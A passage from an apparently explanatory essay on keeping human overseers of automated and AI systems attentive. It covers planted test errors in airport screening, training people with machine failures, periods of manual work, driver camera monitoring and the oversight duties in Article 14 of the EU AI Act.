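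In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these false images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The machines added a false image to 2.9% of bags, and screeners found a growing share of them over that time. In covert tests, where testers tried to smuggle real items through in bags, screeners found 79% of the items, a lower rate than for false images. Screeners who did better on false images also did better in the covert tests. For a screener with a 79% chance of finding a real item, a false-image score one standard deviation higher was associated with a chance of about 85%.

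The scores therefore measure something real, and they come from ordinary work. But the study had no comparison group without false images, so it can't show that planting them makes screeners find more real weapons. The rise over four years could mean that screeners became more skilled or that they came to recognize the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year, so a screener could easily have seen the same gun more than once.

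Airports hope that false images will also counteract the tendency to miss rare targets, and in theory they should, even without a bonus. The inspector described earlier has a d′ of 2, and for her a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. When 0.1% of items are faulty, she catches 17% of the faults. If her employer plants faults in another 5% of items and she treats them like real ones, she will catch about 85%, but her false alarms will rise from 0.2% to about 17% of sound items. In 1,000 ordinary items, she will catch 0.7 more real faults and raise about 165 more false alarms, which does more harm than good if a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm. An airport may still accept this, since a missed bomb is far more than 20 times as bad as an unnecessary search, but a company that reviews routine invoices probably wouldn't. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms,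 because the machines recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which simply broke the rules on liquids or electronics.

It also takes many planted errors to judge one person. In the first half-year, each screener had to see 93 false images before about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year, reaching that level took 189 images, because most screeners now scored close to the maximum. An employer who plants errors in 5% of tasks would need 2,000 tasks per person to collect 100 results. Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard than 70% before requiring anyone to retrain because of a low score.

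### When people recognise the plants

A planted error that looks fake tests whether the reviewer can spot a fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 fake threat images from their airport. Of these, 34% had a visible flaw, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those projected onto bags. The raters had been taught what flaws to look for, so a screener in a hurry would probably notice fewer.

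In Yin and colleagues' model, the reviewer's effort depends on how likely she thinks it is that an ordinary-looking task contains a planted error. Suppose the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10 for each one caught, and the reviewer recognises 34% of them at a glance. Only about 3.4% of the tasks that look ordinary then contain a planted error, so she chooses e = 0.34 instead of 0.5. Because she still collects the bonus on every planted error she recognises, her employer pays slightly more, 0.28 per task, for a third less effort. Her score also overstates how well she catches real errors, because she catches 56% of the planted errors and only 34% of the real ones. Screeners at the airport likewise detected a larger share of false images than of the items in covert tests.

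The best way to keep reviewers from recognising planted errors by their style is to reuse mistakes that the AI really made and someone later corrected. But these are scarce when the AI is very good, and they include only mistakes that somebody found, so a reviewer could do well on them and still miss the kind of error that nobody has noticed yet.

### Letting people experience failures

An approach that needs fewer resources is to let the machine fail during training, in the hope that people stay careful afterwards. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while others were only told that this might happen. The first group later monitored the alarm function more carefully and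 made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did, and followed wrong ones just as often.

People seem to have learned to distrust only the part of the machine that had failed. But the experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a substantial effect on how they treated the diagnoses. A related experiment from the same laboratory, also with 24 people, measured how much information they gathered before accepting a diagnosis. Exposure to rare failures in training made them check significantly more, though still not always enough.

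Skitka's training, which only explained automation bias, had the opposite effect, reducing errors of commission but not errors of omission. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but a trainer who wanted to reduce both kinds of error would have good reason to combine the two methods and to include both wrong advice and missing alarms among the failures.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before, and found that bad experiences had stronger effects than good ones. This is encouraging for training, but people who use a reliable machine see it work every day and fail perhaps once a year, and the extra care that programmers took after a visible defect seemed to be short-lived. Failures in training probably have to be repeated,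 which makes them much like planted errors.

### Returning to manual work

Regular work without the automated system might preserve both attention and skill. Sonny Tambe of Wharton Human AI Research has suggested removing access to AI from time to time for this reason, though it is harder to decide how often.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) includes a model in which skill grows when a person works through a case that the AI would have got wrong, and fades when she leaves a case to the AI. With φ as the rate of learning and γ as the rate of fading, the share of cases she has to work through to keep her skill constant is

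h = γ/(φp + γ).

As the AI improves, p falls and h rises towards 1. On this account, radiologists with a good AI would have to read more than nine scans in ten without relying on it, which would defeat the purpose of having it.

The conclusion depends on how much people learn from cases that the AI would have got right. The model also allows people to learn a fraction κ as much from each of these cases as from a failure. For any κ below 1, the required share still rises with reliability, but it may hardly rise at all. The table assumes that φ is ten times γ.

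| AI's error rate | Share to work through if correct cases teach nothing | Share if they teach a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 26% |
| 1% | 91% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 33% |

A radiologist probably learns something from reading a scan herself, even if a computer would have read it correctly. Even κ = 0.2 makes an otherwise impossible demand possible to meet, though still burdensome. But these numbers are assumed, and the model is about skill, so it can't show whether a week of manual work makes people more attentive the week after. The three-task gauge experiment ended with a period of manual work, so it can't show whether people's improvement during that period would have lasted once the program returned.

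Having people do some cases by hand also adds errors when the machine is better at the job. If Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who were right 72% of the time alone, took a tenth of the cases from an AI that was right 85% of the time, overall accuracy would fall by 1.3 percentage points. One way to avoid most of this loss is to have people record their own answers on some cases before seeing the AI's.

### Watching the supervisor

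The contracting paradox arises because the employer pays for results, and can infer little about effort from them when the machine is nearly always right. A camera records behaviour directly, so its evidence of effort doesn't depend on how often the machine is right. The operator in the Tempe crash looked down so often that checking ten random moments of her trip on public roads would have given about a 98% chance of seeing her do it. But a camera deters nobody if hardly anyone checks the recordings, as was the case at Uber.

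Many cars now monitor the driver and sound an alert when she looks away for too long. The alert can end a dangerous glance or discourage the next one, and the Tempe crash shows how hard it is to rely on ending the glance in time. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and had to brake fully by about two seconds before it to stop in time. An alert three seconds into the glance would have left her about one second to react, but drivers in urgent takeovers need 2.25 seconds on average. An alert after 1.5 seconds would have left her about 2.5 seconds, but it would also sound at many harmless glances, and people tend to stop responding to alarms that are usually needless.

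But the same three-second alert would have sounded seven times in roughly the three minutes before the crash. If repeated alerts had stopped the car or disabled the automation, she would have had a strong reason to put the phone away long before she reached the pedestrian. The San Antonio crash suggests that alerts without consequences deter less.

Monitoring also encourages the behaviour it measures. A driver who knows that a camera follows her eyes will point them at the road, which is a real gain if she would otherwise be watching television but a small one if she is daydreaming. Detection of planted errors is a closer measure of m than gaze is, but planting a hazard such as a stationary lorry on a motorway would be unsafe. For cars, researchers can use simulators to test whether an alert improves hazard detection, then use cameras to check whether drivers on real roads respond to it as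 they did in the simulator.

### Article 14 and the duty to stay alert

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

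These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own safety rules, and an ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

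Most of the article concerns what an overseer is able to do. A recruiter can understand her system's limits, know about automation bias, and have a working button to reject its advice, yet still approve 40 candidates without reading their applications. Skitka's training showed that knowing about automation bias is only a partial remedy. Requiring two separate checks is more promising than adding a second crew member, which made no difference in Skitka's simulator, because neither checker can assume that the other has looked. But it works only if the second person can't see the first one's answer.

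A penalty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If an overseer is punished only after an error has done harm, her incentive depends on p, just as it does when she is rewarded for accuracy. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, she would have to expect a penalty of 500 for each error she misses, in the units of the first example, before she would catch half of the errors. If investigators trace only one missed error in ten back to her, the penalty has to be 5,000. A large enough penalty might also lead her to reject good recommendations to protect herself. No penalty will help her notice an error that the display hides or read 40 applications in the time it takes to read ten.

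An organisation could plant errors, count how many its overseers find, and change the workload, the display or the pay until they find enough. Article 14 allows this but does not require anyone to measure how many errors an overseer catches.
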